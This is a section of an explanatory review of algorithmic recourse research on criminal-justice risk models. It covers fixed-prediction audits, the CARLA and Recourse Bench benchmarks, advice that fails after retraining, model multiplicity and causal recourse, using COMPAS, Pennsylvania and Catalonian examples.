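*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) extends this kind of proof from linear classifiers to models of any type. The method uses the reachable set, which contains every list of feature values that a person could arrive at through the actions open to them. The software builds this set, then runs the model on each member. If any member gets the desired output, the person has recourse. If none does, the person cannot change the prediction, provided the software has checked the complete set. If it has checked only part of the set, the result is inconclusive.

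To build the set of reachable points, a solver finds the smallest permitted action, records where it leads, rules that action out and repeats until no permitted actions remain. The number of combinations can grow very quickly, so when features can change independently, the software handles them separately and combines the results. The method works for features with a limited number of possible values, as in most research models of the ProPublica data. With three age groups and prior counts up to 38, the 30-year-old man with three prior offences has fewer than 100 reachable points if his charge stays the same.

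Kothari and colleagues tested the method on consumer credit. On one dataset, 22% of the people whom a logistic regression rejected had fixed predictions. The share was also 22% for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, but 31% for a random forest of about the same accuracy. A lender could therefore leave fewer people without recourse by choosing a different model, with little or no loss of accuracy.

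They also tested DiCE, which recommended impossible changes to 42% of the people rejected by the XGBoost model and found nothing for another 21% who did have recourse. Many of the impossible recommendations broke rules that link several features, for example that a person whose account history grows by two years must also become two years older. When the researchers enforced only rules about single features, about 99% of the people rejected by the logistic regression seemed to have recourse, but only 78% did. The ProPublica features have fewer such links, so marking each one as fixed or able to change in only one direction rules out most impossible advice.

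The rules in these tests apply to everybody, such as the rule that age cannot decrease, but individuals face further limits. So if someone has no recourse under the universal rules, they have none under that model, while someone who appears to have recourse may in fact have none. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend using such audits to flag harmful models, not to certify safe ones.

### Two audits of criminal-justice models

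Ustun and colleagues propose a different test for recidivism models. A defendant who is predicted to reoffend should be able to get the opposite prediction by "clearing their criminal history". Otherwise, they argue, the model may predict that some people will reoffend because of their age alone. Nobody can clear a criminal history at will, so the test is a thought experiment about what the model relies on. The invented model fails this test because a 23-year-old man with a felony charge scores 0.3, which is not low risk, even with no prior offences.

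A risk score intended for use in Pennsylvania's courts has the same flaw. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) examined the state's Sentencing Risk Assessment Instrument, which adds up points for 37 features and counts a total under 5 as low risk. They held age and sex fixed and let the entire criminal history change as long as it stayed logically consistent, so a person with a prior conviction for violence had to have at least one prior conviction. They found two groups, defined only by age and sex, whose members could not be rated low risk whatever their record.

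Their method searches for confined regions, which are ranges of feature values within which nobody has recourse. It proves that a region is confined by deriving a contradiction. In the invented model, men with a felony charge and at least six prior offences would need a total of zero or less to be low risk, but their total is at least 0.1 even at the most favourable age. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem, guarantees that if a set of linear conditions has no solution, adding them up with suitable weights gives a contradiction of this sort. The software looks for the largest range in which it can find such a contradiction.

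The search covers every possible person in a region, so it needs only the scoring rules and no data about real defendants. Lawless and colleagues showed on credit and social media data that checking known individuals is less reliable. On one credit dataset, an audit of the people in the training data wrongly cleared 37% of the groups examined, because the people without recourse were not in the data.

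Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, summarise the Pennsylvania result as a prediction that every male defendant under 21 will reoffend. They note that experts had scrutinised the score and third parties had audited it periodically, but neither caught the flaw. This is good evidence that searching for fixed predictions can find flaws that ordinary reviews miss, even in a model simple enough to work out on paper.

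Cheon and colleagues then carried out an audit of their own on data about 29,400 people from New York, drawn from a federal study of prisoners released in 1994. They trained models to predict rearrest within three years from 14 features. Their rules let arrest counts fall to zero and let people join education, job training or treatment programmes, while age, sex and time served stayed fixed. They defined the responsiveness of a prediction as

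ρ(x) = the probability that a randomly chosen reachable point gets the desired output

and called a prediction fixed if they could show that ρ was below 1%. This takes at least 299 random draws, all of them unsuccessful. If 1% of the reachable points did lead to the desired output, a run of 299 failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

They report that 17.3% of the people predicted to reoffend had fixed predictions. But the 5,084 people they count as having fixed predictions are 17.3% of the whole dataset, so the share among those predicted to reoffend is probably higher. On the other hand, random draws can miss a rare change that would alter a prediction. For someone with a long record, a clean record is one possibility alongside thousands of partial reductions, so the test may label a prediction as fixed when a clean record would have changed it.

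The researchers also relaxed their rules one at a time to find out which ones blocked recourse. The largest improvements came from allowing changes to age at release and to the entry that marks someone as a drug abuser. The drug abuser entry shows how much recourse depends on the way officials record a fact. Cheon and colleagues assumed that a person could enter drug treatment but could not lose the drug abuser label. Under these rules, a man who completes treatment still has the label that keeps his prediction from changing.

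*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) uses a related measure, which scores each feature separately by the share of reachable changes to it that produce the desired output. For the man of 30, the number of prior offences scores zero. Age scores 70% if the reachable ages run from 31 to 80, because 35 of those 50 ages are over 45. With a limit of ten years, age scores zero too. The score is therefore hard to interpret unless its user states how long the person has.

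### From feature values to real actions

A program can respect all the rules about features and still give poor advice, because a feature value is only an entry in a record. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes several assumptions that make such advice look more useful than it may be. They include the assumptions that each recommended change clearly corresponds to a real-world action, that the training data alone can put different features on a common scale, that a feature matters only for the decision at hand, and that the model will stay the same. The paper also lists the assumptions that the model has only two possible outcomes and that it is monotonic, meaning that changing a feature in one direction never helps at one point and hurts at another.

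Most changes to the ProPublica features don't correspond to actions a defendant can take. He cannot act on "one fewer prior offence". The closest he can come is to petition for an expungement, which changes the record but not his past conduct. For "a misdemeanour instead of a felony", he could try to negotiate, but the prosecutor may want a guilty plea in return. The conviction would then count as a prior offence at his next assessment and add 0.2 to his score in the invented model. It could also affect his applications for jobs and housing, so the assumption that the feature matters only for the present decision is wrong too.

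Getting older reflects a real change, but the advice to the man of 30 depends on the agency keeping the same formula and threshold for 16 years. The agency may switch to another norm group or replace the tool. A promise that he will be rated low risk at 46 is therefore unreliable, even though the calculation is correct.

Barocas and colleagues also see a paradox in using such explanations to respect people's autonomy, because an institution has to know or guess a good deal about a person's life to choose changes that suit them. This may be a modest intrusion for a loan applicant, but a defendant has more reason for caution, since telling a court official that he cannot stop drinking or leave his current friends might count against him.

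### Personal limits and preferences

Recent work tries to build individual circumstances into the search. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, distinguish between hard constraints, which exclude features that a particular person cannot change at all, and soft constraints, which express how difficult the person finds each remaining change. Users might sort features into possible and impossible, rank them, or rate their difficulty on a scale. The program then minimises

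personal cost = sum over the person's actionable features of (difficulty weight × size of the change)

In Budde and colleagues' experiments, hard constraints made it substantially harder to find recommendations that both flipped the output and led to a realistic profile. Soft constraints caused less difficulty, but the program still sometimes recommended changing the features people least wanted to change. They also found that ignoring personal limits can hide differences between social groups in how difficult recourse is. They assume that people will report their limits truthfully, since lying would only get them unsuitable advice. That assumption is reasonable for a loan but doubtful in a criminal case, for the reason given above.

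The ProPublica data leaves hardly anything to personalise, because the universal rules already exclude nearly every feature. Personal limits would matter much more for the interview answers that COMPAS uses but the dataset lacks. For example, finding work may be realistic for one defendant but not for another who has no fixed address.

Research on what advice people prefer comes mainly from other settings. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) recounts the psychologist Ruth Byrne's argument that people affected by decisions often prefer explanations that show how to get a better outcome. In *GAM Coach* (2023), Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested a program that lets users say how hard each change would be and what range they would accept. The 41 crowdworkers in the study, who imagined applying for a loan, preferred plans tailored to their answers over generic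 ones.

These findings support giving defendants actionable advice when there is any. They are little help in deciding what to tell a defendant who has no way to lower his score, and nobody appears to have asked defendants what they would want to be told. Such a defendant might want the reason for his score, grounds to challenge it, or simply an honest statement that he cannot lower it.

### The use of knowing that there is no way out

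A defender of recourse methods could accept these limits and still argue that proving a defendant has no recourse is useful. The defendant is spared from attempting changes that would not help, and his lawyer may decide to dispute the score instead. The proof also gives an auditor a specific fact to act on. Ustun and colleagues point out that an agency that looked for recourse in every unfavourable case would discover the problem with the first person who had no options. The builders could then drop the feature responsible, replace it with one that can improve, or choose another model.

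The Pennsylvania audit makes this reply convincing for scores that combine age and sex with many other facts. The reply is less convincing for research models of the ProPublica data, because the table of features already shows that a defendant can do almost nothing to lower his score. A solver adds little except the age at which the score will fall. The thought experiment with a cleared record is more informative, because it separates people the model rates as high risk because of their record from those it would rate as high risk without one.

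Fixed predictions can also be desirable. Kothari and colleagues note that software for removing harmful content should give fixed predictions, so that malicious users cannot evade it. Some people would similarly say that a long record of violence should raise a person's risk score whatever they do next. A rule that no man under 21 can be low risk is much harder to defend, but a solver cannot show whether such discrimination is acceptable. Lawless and colleagues leave that judgment to the people responsible for the score.

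None of these proofs applies to COMPAS itself, which has different inputs. In Northpointe's equation for violent risk, age at first arrest is fixed. Current age, history of violence and history of noncompliance can only rise, and of these only rising age lowers the score. The only term a person could reduce is vocational and educational problems, by finding work or finishing school. Whether this would bring someone from high to medium risk depends on the weights, which are unpublished. Because the equation is linear, the company could use the integer program of Ustun and colleagues to find out which defendants have any recourse.

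## What recourse experiments on COMPAS found

Only equivant could run that program on COMPAS itself, so published recourse experiments use research models. Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) compared 11 methods in *CARLA*, and Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) assembled 27 in *Recourse Bench*. On the ProPublica data, most methods in both studies flipped nearly every unfavourable prediction. This is weak evidence that defendants have recourse, because neither study measures whether a person could make the suggested changes.

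### What the benchmarks measure

A benchmark runs each method on the same people and models and scores the counterfactuals that come out. Take the 30-year-old man in the invented model and the counterfactual in which he has two prior offences instead of three. It does well on all the main measures:

| Measure | What it records | Result for two prior offences instead of three |
|---|---|---|
| Validity, or success rate | Whether the counterfactual flips the output | It does |
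| Features changed | How many entries differ from the real person's | One |
| Distance | The size of the change, with each feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | About 0.03, if the count runs up to 38 |
| Closeness to real data | Whether the altered person resembles people in the dataset | He does |

The defendant still can't follow the recommendation. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that distances and feature counts are only proxies for actionability and that a full assessment often requires studies with people.

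The CARLA and Recourse Bench benchmarks both abbreviate their measure of closeness to real data as yNN, but they define it differently. In CARLA, it depends on how many of the five most similar people in the dataset have the same favourable prediction as the counterfactual, so higher is better. In Recourse Bench, it is the average distance to the most similar people, so lower is better.

CARLA also counts constraint violations, which are changes to features the researchers have declared fixed. This count comes closest to a test of actionability, but it depends entirely on which features the researchers list. Both benchmarks leave prior offences off the list, so a method can erase convictions without penalty.

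A program can even score higher on validity by giving a worse answer. If no permitted change would help a defendant, a program that correctly reports this scores 0 for him, while one that advises him to change his race scores 1.

### CARLA and the success rate of zero

CARLA's results are now mainly of historical interest, since Recourse Bench covers most of the same methods and many newer ones. CARLA's models imitate the commercial tool, because the paper's appendix defines the unfavourable class as a "high" COMPAS score, although its overview of datasets describes the task as predicting recidivism. A logistic regression predicted this label correctly 84% of the time and a small neural network 85%. Models that predict rearrest on the ProPublica data are right only about two-thirds of the time, but they have a different target, so the gap doesn't show that CARLA's models are better at predicting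 crime.

Pawelczyk and colleagues declared age, sex and race fixed. These are some of their results for the logistic regression:

| Method | Success rate | Average violations per person |
|---|---|---|
| Integer program of Ustun and colleagues | 0.00 | – |
| Growing Spheres | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| DiCE | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| CLUE | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| FACE, nearest-neighbour version | 1.00 | 1.57 |

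Growing Spheres generates random variations on a person's record, at increasing distances, until one changes the prediction. CLUE searches using a second model that has learned what typical records look like. FACE looks for a real person with a favourable prediction, linked to the original person by a chain of similar cases. That person will often differ in age, sex or race, which explains why FACE changed more than half of the three fixed features on average. According to CARLA's overview of methods, CLUE and the software for Wachter and colleagues' search cannot hold features fixed. DiCE can, but it still had 0.90 violations per person, and Pawelczyk and colleagues do not explain why.

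Pawelczyk and colleagues do not explain the zero in the first row, so it does not prove that nobody has recourse once age, sex and race are fixed. They mention that the smallest change this program proposed frequently failed to flip the prediction, so they had the program list 150 actions per person and searched among those.

The Growing Spheres results are strong evidence that the integer program's zero success rate on COMPAS does not prove that no permitted change would work. Growing Spheres averaged 0.02 violations per person, so for about 98% of people it must have found a counterfactual that flipped the same model without changing age, sex or race. The integer program also succeeded for only 52% of people on the income dataset and 39% on the credit dataset, while Growing Spheres again succeeded for everyone. On a linear model, the program should find a permitted change whenever one exists,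 so the most likely cause of the zero is how the library set it up, perhaps the range of values it could choose from. Growing Spheres may also have had an unfair advantage, if some of its random values could not occur in a real record.

Neither 0.00 nor 1.00 estimates the share of defendants with recourse, however, because the permitted changes include having fewer prior offences.

### Recourse Bench and the single change

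Ahmed and colleagues ran their methods on up to 50 people for each combination of dataset and model. On COMPAS, their linear model predicted reoffending with 67% accuracy and their neural network with 69%. They treated age group, race and sex as fixed and criminal history as changeable. The encoded data have seven columns, which would fit the five features used in the tests of DiCE and MACE if each of the three age groups has its own column.

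Of the 22 methods with results for the linear model, 18 had a validity of 1.000, and nine of those changed exactly one column for every person. Ahmed and colleagues describe such results as "a single, highly actionable change".

The distances suggest what the change was. Every column runs from 0 to 1, so switching a yes-or-no column, such as the one for a felony charge, is a distance of 1. Yet the average distance was 0.162 for the method of Wachter and colleagues and 0.169 for two others. The only column with steps that small is presumably the number of prior offences. If it runs up to 38, a distance of 0.162 is about six offences. The change would then be for the defendant to have about six fewer prior offences, which no defendant can act on.

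Four methods changed all seven columns for every person. Two of them, PROBE and ROAR, are designed to give advice that keeps working when circumstances shift. Ahmed and colleagues remark that a user would have to alter every changeable feature, and there they describe all seven as actionable, but their own set-up fixes three demographic features. In the linear tests, PROBE and ROAR also changed all 51 columns of the income data and all 20 columns of the credit data, although the set-up fixed age and sex in both. The software therefore seems not to have enforced the restrictions on these methods.

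PROBE and ROAR also usually seem to have produced profiles that no defendant could match. ROAR's seven changes came to an average distance of 0.663 and PROBE's to 0.375, both less than the distance for switching one yes-or-no column. The methods must therefore usually have moved columns such as sex and felony charge only part of the way from one value to the other.

In Ahmed and colleagues' COMPAS experiments, counterfactuals from the method of Wachter and colleagues had an average distance of 0.027 to the most similar real people, compared with 0.344 for PROBE and 0.430 for ROAR. These results run counter to the paper's conclusion that changing few features often makes a counterfactual less realistic.

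The choice of research model also mattered a great deal:

| Method | Validity, linear model | Validity, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| CoGS | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ROAR | 1.000 | 0.880 |
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 1.000 | 0.740 |
| PROBE | 1.000 | 0.680 |
| CFVAE | 1.000 | 0.380 |
| LARR | 1.000 | 0.000 |

LARR would have seemed perfect if tested only on the linear model. Ahmed and colleagues rightly warn against validating methods only on simple models.

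They also repeated the COMPAS tests with four random samples of people and found only minor variation between samples. But the repeats do not always match the main results. DiCE's average distance on the linear model was 0.348 in the main results and 1.245 in the repeats, with a standard deviation of only 0.079 in the repeats. CFVAE's validity on the neural network was 0.380 in the main results and 0.770 in the repeats. Gaps this large suggest that something other than the sample of people differed between the runs. Most methods reach full validity on the linear model in both sets of results, but a ranking of methods based on small differences would be unreliable.

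### Advice that fails after retraining

The agency may update its model before a person has finished following the advice. Suppose the man in the invented model somehow got his prior offences down from three to two, for a score of −0.1. If the agency refits the model on newer cases and the constant moves from −1.1 to −0.95, his score becomes 0.05 and he is high risk again. With one prior offence, his score would have gone from −0.3 to −0.15, and he would not have returned to high risk.

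ROAR, which Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju introduced in 2021, builds in such a margin. In outline, it chooses the altered person x′ to minimise

the worst loss on x′ among all models close to the current one + λ × d(x, x′)

where the loss is small if a model gives x′ the favourable output. The advice is therefore meant to survive any small change to the model's weights, and the price is a larger change for the person. In Recourse Bench, ROAR's counterfactuals on the linear COMPAS model were about four times as far away as those of Wachter and colleagues' method.

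Recourse Bench has no retraining test on COMPAS, so it doesn't show whether that trade-off brings any benefit there. Its retraining test uses one German credit dataset for the current model and another for the future one. With neural networks, 90% of ROAR's counterfactuals worked on the current model, and its score for validity on the future model was 68%. PROBE's figures were 60% and 34%. Even methods built to be robust can therefore fail often when the data change.

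Barenstein's correction of the ProPublica file would make a natural retraining test for COMPAS. A researcher could compute advice from a model trained on the published file and check whether it still works on a model trained on the corrected file. Most of the advice probably would, because the correction lowers the predicted risks.

### Advice that people carry out imperfectly

A person may also fall slightly short of what the advice requires. In *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who aims to raise their income by $1,000 and manages only $990. PROBE's usual measure of this danger is the invalidation rate:

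invalidation rate = 1 − the probability that f(x′ + ε) is still favourable

Here x′ is the advised profile, which the model accepts, and ε is a random error in reaching it. PROBE users can set a target for this rate. Recourse Bench used the value from PROBE's original paper, 0.35, a target that allows about one in three slightly inaccurate attempts to fail.

Xuan and colleagues object that PROBE adds the same amount of error to every piece of advice, however long it takes to carry out. In their model, each step adds a new error, and later steps start from wherever the earlier ones ended. Their model also treats an error as more likely if it leads to a realistic combination of features. For example, if savings usually rise with income, falling short on both is more plausible than falling short on one and overshooting the other.

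Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, ran a simple test of this kind on COMPAS by adding small random errors to the recommended numbers of prior crimes. Every recommendation still flipped the prediction. The result is hard to interpret because a defendant can't aim for a number of prior crimes and narrowly miss it. An imperfect attempt would more likely mean being arrested again while waiting for age to lower the score.

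Slack and colleagues showed in 2021 that a developer can also exploit instability by training a model whose counterfactuals look fair until someone slightly changes the input.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even without retraining, a person might face a different model, because the data often support many models of almost the same accuracy and the agency could have chosen any of them. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, studied this in recidivism prediction. On the ProPublica data, they found that 44% of people had a prediction that depended on which model was chosen from those up to 1% less accurate than the best one. They call this share the ambiguity. One of these models disagreed with the best one about more than 17% of people.

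The decision about these people may depend on a choice they never hear about. Marx and colleagues argue that those affected should have a say in which model an agency selects. In *Forks over knives*, Greene, Shmueli and colleagues extend the point beyond the choice of model, because equally justifiable decisions during development, testing and deployment can also give the same person different risk scores. One such decision is the choice of norm group for COMPAS.

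A more recent study, Singh and Castillo's *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), found much less disagreement. It examined RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Singh and Castillo compiled data on more than 17,500 prison releases and trained simple scoring models to predict whether a person would return to prison for a new crime within five years. They kept 78 models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups.

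For each person, they calculated the share of pairs of models that gave the same prediction. If r of the K models rate someone as high risk, the share is

1 − r(K − r) / [K(K − 1) / 2]

If 78 models split evenly on a person, about 49% of the possible pairs of models agree, and if eight models dissent from the rest, about 81% do. The average over everyone released in 2019 was 91%, and all 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of people. Most of the disagreement concerned people close to the threshold.

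This result doesn't overturn the earlier finding about COMPAS. Singh and Castillo used different data and a different outcome, and they acknowledge that earlier studies found substantial conflict on COMPAS. They suggest that their extra requirements may have helped. Every model had to treat progress in rehabilitation as lowering risk and keep differences in error rates small, which excluded many models that would otherwise have qualified.

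They propose settling the remaining disagreements by giving each person the lowest score any of the models produces. Castillo (2026) summarised the rule in a post that November as "In case of doubt, prefer the lower risk". Among people who did not return to prison, the rule wrongly rated 27.8% as high risk, compared with 43.0% for single models of the same kind. But it missed 31.1% of those who did return, compared with 17.0% for the single models, which makes it worse for public safety.

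Singh and Castillo did not study recourse, but their results are relevant to it. People near the threshold need the smallest changes to get a better prediction, and under the lowest-score rule many of them would need no change at all. For everyone else, models that make the same prediction may still imply different advice, because the 78 models gave very different weights to the same features, including ones that can improve. Two models might both rate a prisoner as high risk, but one score might depend mainly on education and the other on something else, so a prisoner who followed advice based on the first model might gain little under the second.

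### Training a model so that recourse exists

Most recourse methods take the model as given. Ross and colleagues instead train the model so that people with unfavourable predictions will have a way out. Their training procedure minimises the average, over everyone in the data, of

loss on the person's actual label + λ × loss on the favourable label after the best permitted change

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second penalises the model for anyone who could not get a favourable output even with the most helpful permitted change. Ross and colleagues set λ to 0.8 and trained neural networks on four datasets.

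In their COMPAS test, the label was COMPAS's rating of a defendant's risk of reoffending as high or low. Only the number of prior crimes could change, by up to three quarters of a standard deviation. The table shows the results for recourse found by gradient descent, which searches in small steps. The share rated low risk is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| | Ordinary training (λ = 0) | Training for recourse (λ = 0.8) |
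|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.7% | 56.5% |
| F1 score | 0.739 | 0.717 |
| Rated low risk from the start | About 72% | About 98% |
| Had recourse, among those rated high risk | 57.9% | 100% |

The F1 score combines the share of people rated low risk who really had that label with the share of people with that label whom the model rated low risk. On COMPAS, it is hard to defend Ross and colleagues' conclusion that their approach improves recourse without sacrificing performance. About 55% of the people in the test had the low-risk label, so a rule that called everybody low risk would have had an accuracy of about 55% and an F1 score of about 0.71. The model trained for recourse barely beats that rule. It provides recourse mostly by giving nearly everyone the favourable prediction to begin with, and the 100% in the last row covers only about 10 of the 500 people in each test set.

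Part of the reason is that Ross and colleagues set the model's threshold to get the best F1 score, which on this dataset favours leniency. In the training objective, only the ordinary loss discourages leniency. Making no change counts as a permitted change, so the model can satisfy the second term by rating people as low risk from the start.

Ross and colleagues also use a separate set of cases to choose a threshold that guarantees, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of people from the same population either already have a favourable prediction or can get one through a permitted change. On COMPAS, 99.9% of people had or could get such a prediction from the model trained for recourse, which had an F1 score of 0.721. With its threshold adjusted in the same way, the ordinary model reached 97.2%, with an F1 score of 0.722. On this dataset, training for recourse therefore added very little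 to the effect of a more lenient threshold.

The guarantee is mathematically sound, but what it means depends on which changes the method allows. In one example, Ross and colleagues' method recommends that a defendant with two prior crimes reduce that number to 0.667. They defend treating past events as changeable by arguing that a person may be able to wait and apply again. Waiting would help if the feature counted only recent offences, but it counts all offences over a lifetime. For the defendants in this dataset, the guarantee therefore means that the model would have rated them as low risk if they had committed fewer crimes.

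That promise is somewhat useful as a check on the model, because it limits how many people the model rates as high risk for reasons that a shorter record could not outweigh. It resembles the test that clears a person's criminal history, except that here the history can shrink only by a limited amount.

The same experiment illustrates how little a realism test can detect. Ross and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the recommended profiles from real people. On COMPAS, the classifiers were right between 48% and 56% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, even though people could reach the recommended profiles only by changing their number of past crimes.

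### Whether the dataset is a suitable test

*It's COMPASlicated*, a 2021 paper by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, makes the best-known case against using the ProPublica data in this way. They argue that pretrial risk assessment datasets contain many measurement biases and errors, including the use of arrests as a proxy for crimes. Officials also use their discretion differently, so better results on the dataset may not lead to better outcomes for defendants. And researchers who copy earlier experiments may adopt the value judgements behind them without scrutiny. Bao and colleagues conclude that such datasets are poorly suited to benchmarks that assume the labels are accurate and the results matter in the real world.

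Recourse research provides good examples of the copying they describe. CARLA, Recourse Bench, and Ross and colleagues all treat age, sex and race as fixed and the number of prior offences as changeable. They give at most a sentence of justification for treating past convictions as something a person can change. Barenstein found an error in the COMPAS file that had long gone unnoticed, which is further evidence that people tend to reuse the file without looking at it closely.

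A defender of the practice could reply that a benchmark is only a technical test, which lets researchers compare methods under the same conditions, and that no defendant is affected if a program gives silly advice about a record from 2013. Singh and Castillo compare recidivism prediction to a "model organism", a species that biologists study intensively because so much is already known about it. The defence works for some findings, such as LARR's collapse on the neural network, which concerns the method itself and would be worth knowing even if the labels were random.

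But the ProPublica data has also become a weak technical test, because it has too few features to separate the methods. When nine methods tie at full validity with a single change, the results cannot help anyone choose between them. The defence also holds only if researchers keep their conclusions technical. Calling a change to someone's criminal history "highly actionable" is a claim about people, and the experiment does not support it.

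Researchers could still use the data for a narrower purpose if they allowed the number of prior offences to rise but not fall, and gave a method credit for correctly reporting that a person has no recourse. Under those rules, a validity of 1.000 would usually indicate a mistake. To test whether a method gives good advice, researchers need records with more features that a person can change. In RisCanvi, 23 of the 43 features can vary over time, including education level.

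## Changing the score and changing the risk

Records such as those behind Catalonia's RisCanvi include facts that a prisoner can improve. Finishing a course can change the recorded feature, the model's prediction and his real chance of reoffending, but not always all three. Most recourse methods are designed to change only the prediction.

Here is an invented case, using facts of the kind COMPAS interviewers ask about and the ProPublica dataset lacks. For a man in otherwise average circumstances, the chance of rearrest within two years, in per cent, is

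chance of rearrest = 20 + 2 × days of drug use a month − 10 if he has a job

Work also affects drug use:

days of drug use a month = 12 − 6 if he has a job

A research model has learned the first equation and rates anyone above 30% as high risk. An unemployed man uses drugs on 12 days a month, so the model puts his chance of rearrest at 44%, which is correct. He might do any of these things:

| What he does | Recorded features that change | Prediction | Real chance of rearrest |
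|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the interviewer he uses drugs on 5 days a month | Drug use | Falls to 30% | Stays at 44% |
| Finds a job | Employment and drug use | Falls to 22% | Falls to 22% |
| Stops seeing friends who commit crimes, which the model ignores | None | Stays at 44% | Probably falls |

The first two actions both get him a low rating, but only the second makes a new crime less likely. The third may do as much good as the job, but it doesn't improve his rating.

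### Actions and their side effects

A program that treats features as independent would give this man poor advice. It would calculate that a job lowers his prediction only to 34%, because it would hold his drug use at 12 days. It would therefore tell him either to find a job and cut his drug use by two days a month, or to stay unemployed and cut it by seven, even though the job alone is enough.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that advice should therefore consist of interventions. An intervention sets one variable to a new value and updates everything that depends on it. To calculate those updates, they use a structural causal model, a set of equations with one for each variable. Each equation gives the variable's value from its direct causes and a personal term, which stands for everything the equations leave out. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause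 to its effect produces a causal graph. The graph for the invented case has arrows from employment to drug use and from both to rearrest.

The calculation for one person has three steps. Take another unemployed man, who uses drugs on 15 days a month.

1. Infer his personal term from what is known about him. The equation gives 12 days for an unemployed man, so his term is +3.
2. Change the model to reflect the action, here by setting employment to "has a job".
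3. Recalculate everything else with his personal term unchanged. His drug use falls to 12 − 6 + 3 = 9 days, and his predicted chance of rearrest to 20 + 18 − 10 = 28%.

The search for advice then becomes to

minimise cost(a) over all feasible actions a for which f(x after a) is the desired output

where "x after a" includes every feature that the action changes indirectly. Karimi and colleagues prove that someone who changes only the features named in a counterfactual will in general end up with the promised profile only if those features affect no others.

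The paper's main example is a bank that lends when salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has saved $25,000. The nearest counterfactual has $5,000 more in savings. But if people save 30% of any extra salary, a $10,000 pay rise also adds $3,000 to savings, and $85,000 plus five times $28,000 is $225,000. By the paper's cost measure, the pay rise takes about half the effort of saving the extra $5,000.

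On German credit data, the same method recommended that a 32-year-old man wait a year and ask for $800 less, whereas a search that ignored causes recommended waiting six years. For 50 rejected applicants, the advice that ignored causes required 39% more effort on average with one type of model and 65% more with another. These differences depend on the causal graph, which Karimi and colleagues chose themselves before fitting straight-line equations to the data. Their measure of effort also assumes that waiting six years and borrowing less are comparable sacrifices.

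Side effects can also work against a person. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim describe a lender that judges applicants on income minus spending, and an applicant who falls short by 0.5 units. If spending rises by α for each extra unit of income, the applicant needs 0.5 / (1 − α) more income. When α is 0.5, that is a full unit, twice what the applicant would need if spending stayed the same. When α is 1 or more, no pay rise is enough. Similarly, a job could worsen a defendant's COMPAS violent risk score if his shifts made him miss appointments with a supervising officer, because that score counts a history of noncompliance.

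Causal models also separate features that a person can change directly from features that change only as a result of something else. For example, a man may be unable to cut his drug use by deciding to, but use less once he has work. A list that marks each feature as "actionable" or "not actionable" cannot represent this, and a program that relied on such a list might find no recourse for him.

### How much a causal model has to know

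All of this advice depends on drawing the causal arrows correctly. Suppose heavy drug use keeps people out of work, but work has no effect on drug use. The records would still show employed people using fewer drugs. But getting a job would leave the first man's drug use at 12 days and his prediction at 34%, so he would still be high risk after following the advice. Records of who has a job and who uses drugs cannot by themselves show which way the arrow points.

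A randomised trial would settle the direction, because researchers could offer jobs to some people by lot and compare drug use afterwards. But a trial can show that a programme works on average without showing that it will work for a particular defendant. Plečko and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary worlds. In both, a person has a score of 0.5, which is 0.5 above average, and needs 1. In the first world, an action adds 1 to everybody's score. In the second, it adds 1 and also reverses each person's deviation from the average, so this person ends up 0.5 below the new average. The average gain and the spread of scores are the same in both worlds, so no amount of ordinary or experimental data can distinguish them. Yet this person finishes with 1.5 in the first world and 0.5 in the second, which is still short of the 1 they need.

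Plečko and colleagues also object to keeping the personal term unchanged. In their example, a student scores 0 on an exam with a pass mark of 1 and is told to attend office hours, which add one point. The student would be certain to pass if nothing else changed. But only ability carries over to the second attempt, while stress and sleep vary from one fortnight to the next, so the chance of passing is 50%. Much more can change between two COMPAS assessments, including where a person lives and whom they live with, so a firm promise to a defendant would be even less reliable.

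Their remedy is to collect records of the same people before and after they follow advice. They tested it on home-loan data, partly with simulated results. They assume that the causal graph is correct and that no hidden factor influences two variables at once. ProPublica's two-year file has only one row per person, so it doesn't contain such records.

Karimi and colleagues accept that the true causal model is rarely known and call this a valid criticism of any method that recommends actions. Their best reply is that methods without a causal model also rely on causal assumptions. Recommending that the unemployed man cut his drug use by seven days while ignoring employment amounts to assuming that no feature influences any other, which is less plausible than most causal graphs a researcher would draw.

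### Gaming and improvement

Causal recourse of this kind still looks for actions that change the prediction. It would recommend that the first man understate his drug use if that were the easiest action on its list. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) illustrates the problem with car insurance. Cautious drivers tend to buy minivans, so a model predicts fewer accidents for minivan owners. A reckless driver who buys one gets a cheaper policy but drives as badly as before. Researchers call an action gaming if it changes the prediction without changing the outcome being predicted, and improvement if it changes the outcome itself.

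König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup's *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) puts improvement into the search. The task is to

minimise cost(a) over all actions a for which P(good outcome after a, given what is known about the person) ≥ γ

Here γ is a confidence level that the user chooses, such as 90%. For a defendant, the good outcome would be no rearrest. The formula doesn't include the model's prediction. Since only causes of the outcome can change it, the search never recommends changing a symptom.

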